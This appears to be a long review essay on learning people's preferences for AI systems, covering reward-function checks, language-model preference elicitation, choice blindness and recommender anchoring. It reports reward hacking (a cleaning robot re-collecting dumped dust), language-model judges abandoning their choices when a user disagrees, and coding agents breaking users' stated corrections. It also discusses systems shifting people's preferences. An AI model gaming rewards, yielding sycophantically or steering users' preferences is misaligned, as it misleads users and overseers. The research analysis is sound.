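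The highest-scoring trajectories are implied choices, since they are what the robot would do if it started work now. They are especially worth checking because picking the action with the highest estimated value tends to select the largest overestimate. Suppose a robot can choose among 1,000 equally good actions, and its estimates of their value have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The errors average out to zero, so a random sample of actions would reveal no overall bias. But the robot will choose the action with the highest estimate, which will be about 3.2 points too high on average.

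In extreme cases, this leads to reward hacking, where a robot gets a high score without doing what the person wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for collecting dust might tip out its dustbin and collect the same dust again. A person who saw that trajectory in a simulation could reject it before the robot tried it. In the experiments with ReQueST, this kind of feedback corrected reward hacking before deployment, but the users were simulated. A simulated user knows the true reward, so it never overlooks a bad trajectory or approves one because it looks sensible.

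*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) applied ReQueST to more realistic virtual environments, with feedback from real people. The method involved about a tenth as many instances of unsafe behaviour as ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. This strongly supports learning from hypothetical behaviour instead of accidents. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing people the choices their feedback implied, which were the trajectories that the reward function rated highest.

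### Scoring a reward function against a person's ranking

Engineers often write reward functions by hand, then train a robot and watch its rollouts to see whether they got the weights right. They may have to retrain it after every change. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, offer a faster check called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks some existing trajectories, the reward function ranks the same ones, and the coefficient measures how far the two rankings agree. Without ties, it is

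(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Their example is a self-driving car. The reward function gives 10 points for a safe journey, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time gets 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average, so the reward function ranks it above a parked car. Most people would rather leave the car parked. Their ranking matches the reward function's on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. The disagreement shows that the penalty for crashing is too small. A crash would have to score below −90 for the parked car to rank higher.

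To test the coefficient, the researchers asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a simulated agent that had to find food and water. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and had to choose the reward function that suited the expert better.

| Information about each reward function | Better function chosen |
|---|---|
| The function alone | 65% |
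| The function and its coefficient | 93% |
| The function, its coefficient and a graph comparing the rankings | 95% |

Both improvements were statistically significant, and participants also found the task less demanding with the coefficient. However, the ranking came from the task's own measure of success rather than from an expert, and that same measure determined which reward function was better. The study shows that people can use a reliable score, but not that a real person's ranking would produce one.

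*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) then reports a harder test. Another 11 practitioners set eight weights from scratch for a simulated spacecraft that had to land on a pad. This time the preferences came from a person, one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. Participants saw 15 of those pairs. Whenever they changed a weight, they all saw each trajectory's new total reward, so they could check which clip in each pair scored higher under their reward function. Six also saw the coefficient.

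The spacecraft later landed on the pad in 63% of attempts with reward functions from the group that saw the coefficient, and in 20% with those from the other group. This comparison is especially relevant because both groups had already seen implied choices. The more successful group also had a single number that summarised those choices, so they didn't have to check 15 pairs after every change. But the groups were tiny, and the result was significant only on a one-sided test (p = .042); a two-sided test would give about .08.

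Someone who keeps changing the weights until the coefficient rises is fitting the reward function to the ranked trajectories, so the coefficient no longer measures how well the function will predict held-out choices. Landing success is a better test because it depends on what the spacecraft does afterwards. Participants were also working towards the expert's preferences, so they had no opportunity to decide that the ranking was wrong.

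The coefficient didn't make the work quick, either. Participants adjusted the weights an average of 44 times with it and 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore trained reward functions automatically to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. A program can fit a reward function to a person's rankings, so the person's time may be better spent on cases that reveal missing features.

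### Explaining the whole reward function

People could also correct a reward function after a robot explains it. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, distinguish explanations that list features and weights from explanations that show behaviour. They predicted that lists would work better for simple reward functions and environments, and that showing behaviour would work better for complicated ones. The result of the coffee experiment, which involved only four features, is compatible with this prediction, though naming one uncertain feature is much less than explaining a whole reward function.

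Sanneman and Shah proposed to test understanding by asking people to describe the robot's priorities, pick out the features it uses, predict which trajectory it would prefer, and demonstrate its ideal behaviour. They report no results in their paper. All four tests would also measure whether people understand the reward function, not whether they can improve it.

Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, show how the reward would have changed if a robot had acted differently. For example, a car that drives straight might get 4 points, while one that starts in the same place and swerves gets 2. From the difference, a person could guess that the reward function penalises swerving, which she could not have learned from a single trajectory. But the evaluation gave the explanations to a neural network as a stand-in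 for a person. The network became better at predicting the rewards of new trajectories, which shows that the explanations contain information about the reward function. The evaluation didn't test whether people could extract that information and use it to correct a mistake.

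## Does it work when a language model represents the person?

The robots' reward functions had weights only for features someone had already defined. A language model can act as the preference model without predefined features. The analyst gives it the person's answers, or a written profile of her, and asks what she would choose. If the assistant's user writes "not now, it's bedtime", a language model can use her reason the same evening. It may also hold back messages during her child's bath, because its training text contains many descriptions of bedtime routines.

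A language model can also state its guess about her in words, such as "you mind interruptions when you're with your child", and she can reply the same way. But it has no table of weights for the analyst to look up, so its description of her may not match how it predicts her choices. Her corrections are also less certain to take effect. When the analyst gave bedtime a negative weight, interruptions became less likely at every bedtime, whereas a language model can fail to apply her correction even when it is in the prompt.

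### Questions and edge cases

Early work focused on asking better questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2025, first released in 2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 interview people and then predict their judgements from the transcript, a method they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). The model can ask open questions or make up an edge case and ask for a verdict. It might ask the flat-hunter whether she would accept a 50-minute journey if there were a nursery next to the flat. Ordinary active learning could use that case only if it were already in its pool of examples.

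VentureBeat's *How can AI better understand humans* reports that the study recruited 388 paid participants for three tasks: recommending content, moral reasoning and deciding which email addresses are valid. The interviews improved predictions by about 0.05 on a scale where zero means no improvement. Li and colleagues conclude that GATE is "(sometimes)" more accurate than the alternatives. Participants reported that the interviews took less effort than writing a prompt or labelling examples, and raised considerations they hadn't thought of. GPT-4 did not tell participants what it expected them to say, so these gains come from good questions, not from participants correcting the choices their preferences implied.

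Several later systems try to improve the questions. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) describes one, STaR-GATE, which rewards a language model for asking clarifying questions that turn out to be useful. In the paper's own method, the model considers many possible interpretations of a request and asks yes-or-no questions that rule some out. This is meant to stop it from asking only about the interpretation it already finds most likely.

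### Telling people which features seem to matter

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested the system mentioned earlier that guesses which features explain a person's judgements. In the first of two studies, 21 people watched a simulated farm where four agents each owned an orchard, and judged whether one agent was behaving "respectfully", by their own definition of the word. In the second, nine people judged dilemmas in which a self-driving car had to stay on course or swerve, with different people or animals at risk.

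The dialogue has two loops. In the preference construction loop, the system sorts recorded behaviour into clusters and shows the person a typical example from each. She says whether the agent was respectful and why. The language model then lists the features she seems to be using and suggests others. In an example from Blair and colleagues' earlier paper, the model tells someone that she seems to care whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and that she could also consider whether it picks up garbage or steals apples. The person then says whether the guess is right, and she can judge the examples again if the suggestions have changed her mind.

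In the uncertainty reduction loop, the language model uses the whole conversation to estimate how she would label new examples. The system measures uncertainty as

uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.90, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.10. The system asks her to explain the most uncertain example, adds her answer to the conversation and looks for the next one. To save time, the studies allowed only one pass through each loop.

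Afterwards, each participant labelled 50 scenarios. Blair and colleagues used 20 of them to compare the system with a similar one that collected examples with explanations but had no reflective dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on up to 30 labels per person. The farm results are given as balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on "respectful" cases and the accuracy on "disrespectful" cases, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

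| Preference model | Farm (balanced accuracy) | Driving dilemmas (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without it | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on the person's own 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue raised accuracy by 9 percentage points in the farm study (95% interval 5 to 13) and by 12 in the driving study (4 to 27). Each person had 20 test scenarios, so this is about two more correct predictions per person. The driving result is less impressive than it looks, because accuracy without the dialogue was little better than chance.

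An ordinary network did much better on the driving dilemmas, but it had the advantage of receiving each scenario as a list of 26 numbers, which means somebody had already chosen the features. A network that worked from pictures of the scenarios reached only 67% with the same number of labels. But labelling was faster than the dialogue, which took more than 18 minutes. Participants labelled 50 dilemmas in about 12 minutes, so 30 would have taken about 7.

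On the farm, 30 labels would again have taken about half as long as the dialogue, but the network trained on them did 9 points worse. Participants' explanations mentioned 12 different features, and only one pair of people used the same set. The dialogue therefore seems most worthwhile when the analyst doesn't know which features matter and people disagree about them.

These studies were small, and the system ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than the language models of 2026. A newer model would probably predict people's labels better, but it might do so even without the dialogue, so it is hard to guess how much the dialogue would help.

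A bigger problem is that participants gave their labels after the dialogue, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. If someone starts to care about garbage because the system mentioned it, her labels will depend on garbage, and the conversation will contain the reason. The version without the dialogue could then do worse even if it accurately describes what she thought at the start. If participants had also labelled some scenarios beforehand, the researchers could have measured how much of the gain came from these changes.

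Of the three kinds of feedback, the system gave people a description of the model. It asked them about examples it was unsure of but didn't show them its predictions, so nobody corrected an implied choice.

### Correcting what the model infers from each choice

A much larger experiment measured whether corrections improve predictions. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) studied choices between films and between responses to everyday moral dilemmas. They first asked a language model why people might prefer one option to another, then had it condense the reasons into ten dimensions for each domain. The dimensions for films included humour and action, and those for responses to dilemmas included privacy and respect for tradition. The preference model is a weighted sum of these dimensions, and the person's choices determine the weights.

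Each participant made 20 choices, and about a third did nothing else. The other 594 also saw three inferences after every choice, such as that they love action films. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change it on a five-level scale.

This deals with a problem that choices alone can't solve. If someone picks a funny action film over a quiet drama, she may like jokes, like action or dislike drama. When she removes the inference about action, the model can give humour more of the credit. The program then chooses the weights that minimise

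misfit to her choices + (λ/2) × ‖weights‖² + (μ/2) × ‖weights − feedback‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, so the second term keeps the weights small. The third term pulls the weights towards her feedback, which is the average of the inferences she accepted or changed, with those she removed counted as zero. A larger μ makes the model rely more on what she said and less on what she chose.

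To test the model, Wojtowicz and colleagues left out one choice at a time and predicted it from the others. They compared each person's model with and without her feedback. The table shows results with settings tuned on other participants and with the settings the program used during the experiment. The last column shows how strongly people preferred a summary of themselves that included their feedback, where zero means no preference.

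| Feedback | Change in accuracy, tuned settings (points) | Change in accuracy, original settings (points) | Preference for the summary with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 | +1.1 (not significant) | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films, five levels | +2.6 | +0.5 (not significant) | +1.37 |

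Corrections helped in three of the four cases, provided the program gave them the right weight. The largest gain was only about one more correct prediction in 22. Finding the right weight for a new domain would require a pilot study, for which Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest about 50 people. It isn't clear why removing inferences worked best for dilemmas and not at all for films.

Good dimensions improved predictions more than corrections did. Among people who gave no feedback, the language model's ten dimensions predicted choices 8.1 points better than ten random ones for dilemmas and 6.8 points better for films. Random dimensions are a weak comparison, though. For films, ten dimensions found by a standard statistical method did about as well as the language model's, so naming the dimensions made the preference model readable but no more accurate.

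Feedback was most useful when the model had seen only a few choices. By the end of the session, the models with and without it had almost converged. People who gave feedback responded to 60 inferences on top of their 20 choices, and no group spent that time making more choices instead, which might have helped as much. The held-out choices also came from the same short session, so the gains may not last until another day. Holding out a choice is a clean test only if the analyst also holds out the feedback on it, because the inferences a person accepts are derived from what she chose.

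In the film results, people who could keep or remove inferences strongly preferred the summary that included their feedback, even though the feedback had not improved predictions. They may simply have liked seeing their own edits in it.

Participants saw some implied choices at the end, when the program showed them one prediction from each model for pairs of options where the two models usually disagreed. In all four groups, people rated the prediction from the model with feedback as more accurate. But they could only rate the predictions, so the experiment didn't test whether correcting an implied choice improves later predictions.

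### Turning corrections into rules

A language model can also summarise what it has learned as a list of rules, which the person can read and another model can use. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes a system called CLIPR that does this. It asks a few questions, writes rules such as "always serve drinks cold", and acts on them. The person accepts each action or names a better one. If accuracy in the latest batch of actions falls well below its usual level, the system may ask what went wrong and propose a new rule. Under the setting used in most of the experiments, if accuracy averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 8 points, the system would consider asking only when accuracy fell below 68%.

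The system adopts the new rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions it has made since the last change. If the assistant's user refused an interruption at bedtime but had accepted messages in the afternoon, this check would probably reject "never interrupt her" but would accept "never interrupt her at bedtime". The check also offers some protection against a language model that gives way whenever a user objects. But it assumes that preferences are stable. If she had started a demanding job and now wanted fewer interruptions all day, her old answers would count against a rule that reflected this change.

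Most of the evidence comes from simulated users. In three sets of household tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 played a user with a fixed profile, and CLIPR chose the preferred action in 83%, 48% and 67% of cases. GATE, which predicts from the raw transcript, did so in 64%, 34% and 60%. CLIPR also recovered when it started with rules that contradicted the user's preferences, so corrections can fix wrong initial rules if the person giving them is reliable.

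Thirty real people then tried CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER, a system that learns from users' edits, on ambiguous kitchen tasks. CLIPR was right 84% of the time in familiar situations, compared with 70% for GATE and 61% for CIPHER. In unfamiliar situations it scored 87%, not significantly better than GATE's 85%. All but one participant agreed that the rules represented their preferences.

This is good evidence that writing preferences down as rules helps, but weaker evidence that correcting them does. The results don't show how much CLIPR learned from its opening questions and how much from later corrections. The tasks also had correct answers, and the study held one preference profile fixed across all three systems, so it may have measured how well the systems captured a given profile more than how well they predicted what each person would freely choose.

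A language model may not follow a rule even when the rule is right. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined long transcripts of real work with coding agents and found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a user's correction. From these they built 19 tasks with 29 preferences to check, then tested six language models. The models satisfied 32% of the preferences without any rules and 55% with the rules written in the prompt. Some models repeated a rule in their plans and then broke it.

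The figure rose to 70% when each rule stated where it applied and a separate check compared the model's work with the rule. Zhou and colleagues built a system called TellOnce on this result. It turns a correction into such a rule and decides whether the rule applies everywhere or only in one project. In their main experiment, simulated users corrected the agents during some tasks. The researchers then froze the rules and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. TellOnce had the fewest violations in all six combinations of language model and benchmark. With GPT-5.6 Luna on one benchmark, it violated 35% of the applicable preferences, compared with 74% for the best competing system.

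### Profiles that people can read and edit

A profile describes the person instead of telling the model what to do. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) describes a film recommender that bases its recommendations on a written profile of each user. A user can delete a sentence that wrongly says she dislikes a genre, or add that she enjoys horror. The paper tests whether such profiles predict ratings as well as the user's full history of reviews, which is a different question from whether her edits improve the predictions.

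In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) had an AI system build interfaces for three people's own tasks over three or four days. As it did so, the system learned a profile of how each person liked to be asked for their preferences, for example how often and how insistently. When shown their profiles, all three people broadly recognised themselves. When they saw the profile as six sliders, they said they would rather adjust the sliders than pick individual techniques from a list.

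However, the profiles did not predict behaviour very well. Kim and colleagues used each person's early sessions to predict whether she would respond to later prompts. The average squared errors of the predicted probabilities were 0.25, 0.16 and 0.26, compared with 0.28, 0.17 and 0.24 for predictions based on all three people together. Always predicting 50% would give an error of 0.25. Personal history was better at predicting how two of the participants felt about the prompts. The study did not test whether adjusting the sliders improved any of these predictions.

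The three participants had no other person's profile to compare with their own, so their agreement is weak evidence that they could recognise an accurate one. *PRISM-X*, the follow-up study mentioned earlier, uses a stricter design. People talk to four language models, including one with no personalisation and one trained on everybody's preferences, and rate how likely each is to have been personalised to them.

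Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, based profiles on a standard questionnaire about 19 values, such as security, achievement and care for others. They took 152 varied profiles from a survey of 959 Americans and had a language model give advice tailored to each. Another language model rated which values the advice expressed. The rank correlation between these ratings and the person's profile was 0.13 without personalisation. It rose to 0.29 when the prompt contained the whole profile, and to 0.37 when it focused on the few values most relevant to the question. With additional training as well, it reached 0.52.

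Real people filled in the questionnaires but did not correct the profiles, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they were not trying to predict users' choices. A response can match someone's stated values without being the one she would choose. Chen and colleagues, for example, found only a weak link between stated priorities and ratings. The 51 people who rated some of the responses did find the targeted values slightly more prominent in the tailored ones, at 4.62 on a six-point scale compared with 4.44.

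The advice was least faithful to people who cared most about values such as power and status, even after personalisation. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that these values conflict with the cautious, considerate behaviour that language models learn in training. If so, a language model's errors about people will tend to be in the same direction, and someone with unusual priorities will have more to correct.

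### How far to trust simulated users

Simulated users cost little and don't tire of questions, and researchers know exactly which preferences they were assigned. They are useful for checking whether a system can recover from bad rules or misleading answers, which would be tedious to test on people. But a simulated user with a fixed profile doesn't work out its preferences while answering, as a person might.

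Wojtowicz and colleagues ran their experiment on both simulated and real people, which allows a rare direct comparison. With the original settings, feedback raised accuracy on dilemmas by 3.7 points for simulated people who could keep or remove inferences, compared with 1.8 points for real people. When people used five levels instead, the gains were 5.7 points for simulated people and 1.1 for real people. For films, the gains for simulated people were 1.2 points in both cases, while those for real people were 0.1 and 0.5 points, respectively.

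The simulation therefore at least doubled every gain. It also got the order wrong for dilemmas, where it favoured the five-level scale. The simulated people chose according to the same kind of weighted sum that the program fitted, and they described their own weights correctly about 90% of the time. Real people may weigh things in ways that the ten dimensions miss, or know their own weights less well. CLIPR and TellOnce used language models as their simulated users, so they could exaggerate the gains by a different amount, but measuring that would take a study with real corrections and later choices.

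## Does the feedback reveal preferences or change them?

A person may accept an implied choice simply because someone has shown it to her. She then agrees with the model more often, but the model gets no better at predicting what she would choose on her own.

Suppose the AI assistant's model correctly predicts 70% of its user's unprompted choices. When she is shown a prediction, there is a 30% chance that she approves it regardless of whether it is correct, and otherwise she approves it only if it is correct. She will then approve 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79% of the predictions. If a worse model predicted only 60% of her unprompted choices, she would approve 72% of its predictions. A developer who compared the worse model's 72% approval rate with the better model's 70% accuracy on unprompted choices would pick the worse model.

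Testing the model on held-out choices solves this problem only if seeing the model's predictions has no lasting effect on the person. If the predictions change what she wants, her later choices will fit the model better, and the change in her will look like an improvement in the model.

### Defending a choice nobody made

The best-known evidence for this worry comes from an experiment published in 2005 by the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues. They asked people to choose between two photographs of faces and then explain their choice. Sometimes they secretly swapped the photographs, so people were explaining why they had picked the face they had rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. Psychologists call this choice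 blindness. In a later study, where people's stated moral attitudes were reversed, they noticed between a third and a half of the reversals.

Wu tried the same trick on the kind of comparisons used to train language models. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better AI response in 20 pairs. After four of these choices, Wu used the next page to show them the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify their choice. The page didn't include the other response or any label that might have revealed the swap. People failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps.

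When choosing between explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, a participant preferred one that mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed a response that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

The 91% probably overstates how many people were fooled. A swap counted as detected only if the person explicitly wrote that this was not the response they had chosen. Eleven people made all 18 detections, and another nine said nothing at the time but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of the written reasons also fitted the response the person had originally picked. Wu argues that this makes no practical difference, because a company that collects ratings can't see suspicions people don't report.

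Many of the preferences may also have been weak. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Someone who only slightly preferred one response has little reason to object when the other one appears.

People had already made their choices when the swaps occurred, so the swaps didn't corrupt the choices themselves. To see what corrupted choices would do, Wu trained reward models on data with a known share of the labels reversed at random. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. With half the labels reversed, the data contained no information about preferences. Picking the best of up to 64 responses with the resulting model worked no better than picking at random, yet the winning response's score kept rising as the number of candidates grew. A rising score is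 therefore poor evidence that a system is getting closer to what people want.

The greater danger to the loop comes from the reasons people give for their choices. An analyst who hears "it's bedtime" adds a feature for bedtime. If people can give equally fluent reasons for choices they didn't make, the analyst may add a feature that had nothing to do with the original choice.

But these experiments differ from the loop because the participants had received false information about something they had already done, and most people reasonably trust a web page to record a click correctly. Someone who checks an implied choice gets an honest prediction about a case she hasn't judged, and she can see both options. "The model thinks you would choose the £900 flat" is easier to disagree with than "you chose the £900 flat". Choice blindness shows that a confident explanation doesn't prove a preference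 existed beforehand, but it doesn't show that people would approve 91% of wrong predictions.

### Language models under pressure

Wu also tested 15 language models that could replace human judges. Each model chose between two responses and gave its reasons. The experimenter then calmly thanked it for preferring the other response and asked why that one was stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

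Much of this success depended on the written record. When the models had given a choice without reasons, four of them became much easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1, for example, accepted 52% of the false claims instead of 1.5%.

In another condition, the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but added, "I think Response B is much better. I think you should reconsider" (or Response A, if the model had chosen B). The median model switched 91% of the time. This figure covers 13 models and leaves out two others for which a coding error had mixed the two conditions. So most of the models could tell what they had chosen but usually switched when the experimenter disagreed.

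The models were older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so the figures may not apply to those. They are still a reason for caution about studies that use language models as simulated users. If a simulated user switches to whichever option the system seems to favour, its agreement with the system will rise whether or not the system has learned anything.

### Ratings that follow the display

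Experiments with recommender systems resemble this feedback more closely, because people see a real or altered prediction of their own rating. *Is seeing believing?* (2003) found that users shifted their ratings towards the prediction they saw, whether or not it was accurate, but could detect systems that manipulated the predictions.

*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013) reports three laboratory experiments. In the first two, people watched a television programme and rated it immediately afterwards. Their ratings moved towards the system's prediction, even though they had little need of it to judge a programme they had just seen. The effect was linear, meaning that a prediction twice as far off moved ratings about twice as far. It also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so it was more than an automatic response to seeing a number.

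A linear pull can be written as

reply = own rating + k × (displayed rating − own rating)

where k is the strength of the pull. Suppose for illustration that k is 0.3. A woman who would have given a film 3 stars sees a prediction of 4 and replies 3.3. The model was wrong by a full star, but its measured error is only 0.7. Every error shrinks by 30% in the same way, although the model hasn't changed.

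The distorted ratings then become part of the system's data and, according to *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems*, make later recommendations worse. One remedy the paper explores is to adjust the ratings afterwards. If k is known, the woman's own rating is (3.3 − 0.3 × 4) / 0.7 = 3. Like Daee and colleagues' correction, this works only if people respond to the display as the formula assumes.

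Changing the display reduces the bias a little. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that showing predictions as graphics biased ratings less than showing them as numbers, but no design removed the bias. It arose partly because the prediction and the answer used the same scale. Showing people an implied choice may be especially likely to bias them, because "you would choose A" has exactly the same form as the answer the analyst asks for.

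### What people know before they see a prediction

*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides evidence that people know something about their preferences before a system displays a prediction, so the display could distort preferences they already have. The film site MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they said they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day after answering.

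| Forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Pairs of one member's films in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| The member's own guess | 0.69 | 72% |
| MovieLens's prediction | 0.34 | 56% |
| Recommenders trained by the researchers | 0.54 to 0.59 | 64% to 67% |

Adding the member's guess to all the computer forecasts reduced the squared error by 26%. The trained recommenders were not significantly worse than people at putting films in order, and on old films with many ratings they did at least as well. But people had information about how much they would like a particular film that the ratings data lacked. A display that pulls a person's answer towards the model's prediction would destroy some of that information.

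A guess might also influence the rating that follows it, if people like to be consistent. Chen and colleagues checked for this using members who had rated a film years earlier but later reported that they hadn't seen it. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.67 with those old ratings, which the guesses could not have affected. Half-forgotten films aren't quite the same as new ones. More generally, though, a preference someone already held should help predict choices they made before seeing any feedback.

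### Training people to fit the model

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats influence as a tool, whereas most researchers treat it as a source of error. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI system on people's judgements about its behaviour. To learn from those judgements, the system has to assume a rule by which people make them. The paper suggests that if people follow a different rule, one could change how they answer instead of changing the assumed rule.

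Their participants compared short trips by a delivery van in a simple computer game. The van loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin, and gets 50 points for reaching its destination. Suppose it starts seven moves from the destination and makes three moves in each of two trips:

- Trip A goes the wrong way but picks up two coins. The score so far is −3 + 2 = −1. The destination is now ten moves away, so the best possible final score is −1 − 10 + 50 = 39.
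- Trip B heads straight for the destination. The score so far is −3, and the best possible final score is −3 − 4 + 50 = 43.

Someone who judges by the score so far prefers A. This rule, called partial return, is the usual assumption in RLHF. Someone who judges by the best possible final score prefers B. In a game without random events, this is equivalent to the regret rule, which measures how far the decisions on a trip fall short of the best ones.

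The researchers tried to move people towards each rule in three ways. They displayed the relevant score for each trip, trained people to calculate it, or changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". They also trained people in the van game and tested them in a different game. The table shows how many choices matched each rule.

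| Method | Score so far: without influence | Score so far: with influence | Best final score: without influence | Best final score: with influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the scores | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In the original game, displaying the scores and training people both worked for both rules. The other two methods significantly increased only how well people's choices matched the score so far. In a version of the game with random events, no question significantly moved people towards the rule it was meant to encourage, and one moved them towards a different rule. The first experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had only nine or ten. The statistical tests treated their several hundred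 choices as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as teaching people to express themselves in terms the algorithm can interpret. They had taught everyone the game's points beforehand, so participants' goals stayed the same while their way of answering changed. The researchers could also check the results against the true points. In most comparisons, reward functions learned from the influenced choices produced near-optimal driving more often. But when people were trained to use the score so far, the learned reward functions were worse than the control group's, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of recovering the points from that kind of answer.

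During the test, the researchers asked the trained participants which path had "the highest score so far", or the highest possible final score, rather than which path they preferred. The participants' preferences may not have changed, but their answers were no longer a record of those preferences. When the researchers asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), the average was 6.3 for the best final score but only 4.2 for the score so far.

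The table also suggests that the training hid useful evidence. In every comparison, people's uninfluenced choices matched the best final score more often than the score so far. A researcher who had assumed the usual rule could have learned from this that it was wrong. Training people until 75% of their choices fitted the rule would have made the error much harder to see.

Both readings are reasonable for a game in which researchers set the points. The critical reading matters more for value learning, where nobody knows the true points. Any scores shown would have to come from the model the person is supposed to correct. If the flat-hunter learns to rank flats by the model's scores, her choices will match the model perfectly and give it no evidence about the nursery.

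### Discovery, reflection or manipulation

Suppose the flat-hunter first picks a dark flat over a sunny one that costs £150 a month more. The model predicts she would choose the sunny flat. She looks again and says, "Actually, yes." Her answer could mean at least three things.

Perhaps she wanted the sunny flat all along and her first answer was a mistake. The feedback would then have helped to reveal a preference that was already settled. RLHF usually treats people's answers this way. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) explains that RLHF methods assume people's judgements reflect a true reward function, apart from noise. The film forecasts give this view some support, as does the fairly high consistency of people's answers in the kidney study.

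She may instead have had no settled preference about light and formed one when the prediction made her think about it. Philosophers have defended this kind of process. In reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous, people compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and revise whichever seems less convincing, until the two fit together. The loop works similarly, with the preference model in place of the principles. On this view, it doesn't matter that she changed her mind, as long as she did so for reasons she accepts.

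However, people can reach different equilibria from the same starting point, as in the example of the three flats, and whoever chooses which conflict to show them first may decide the result. Some philosophers therefore ask for a wide reflective equilibrium, in which people also consider rival principles and the arguments for them. An analyst could move towards this by showing the flat-hunter two models that fit her answers about equally well, with the best reason for each.

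The third possibility is manipulation. She may have said yes because the computer's prediction sounded confident, and would have agreed just as readily if it had predicted the dark flat. She might still believe she had thought it over. Participants whose idea of respect changed during a dialogue with a language model could have been reflecting or following its suggestions, and researchers may not be able to tell which from a record of the conversation.

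More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person. She could have a firm view about travel time, need to think about natural light, and accept the computer's prediction about balconies. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that choosing something changes how much people value it mainly when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. If predictions work the same way, they will influence people most where the analyst most needs help.

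Kanwal and Tran argue that no method of asking people what they want is neutral. AI systems will inevitably shape preferences, so designers should limit how they do so. Three of their proposed limits are especially relevant here:

- Reflective endorsement requires that a person, looking back, should not wish things had gone differently.
- Bounded influence restricts how far and how fast a system moves people's preferences, compared with a baseline.
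- Epistemic integrity requires that a system should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate.

Reflective endorsement is not enough on its own. Kanwal and Tran judge what happened by the preferences the person has at the end. A successful manipulation would pass this test, because the person would judge it by the preferences it had given her.

Bounded influence helps with this, and it is measurable:

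influence = distance between average preferences with the system and average preferences under the baseline

For example, if people who see predictions end up valuing ten minutes less travel at £75 a month on average, and similar people who don't see them value it at £60, the influence is £15. The limit would apply both to each step and to the total over time. But it would restrict good changes as well as bad ones. Someone who realises that she has underestimated the strain of commuting may be right to change her valuation by £15. Choosing the baseline is also a moral decision. Kanwal and Tran suggest using minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings, but a human tutor in education.

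An even stricter rule would let a system act only if the result were at least as good as doing nothing, judged by each preference the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran point out that a system following this rule would often do nothing.

### Tests both sides could accept

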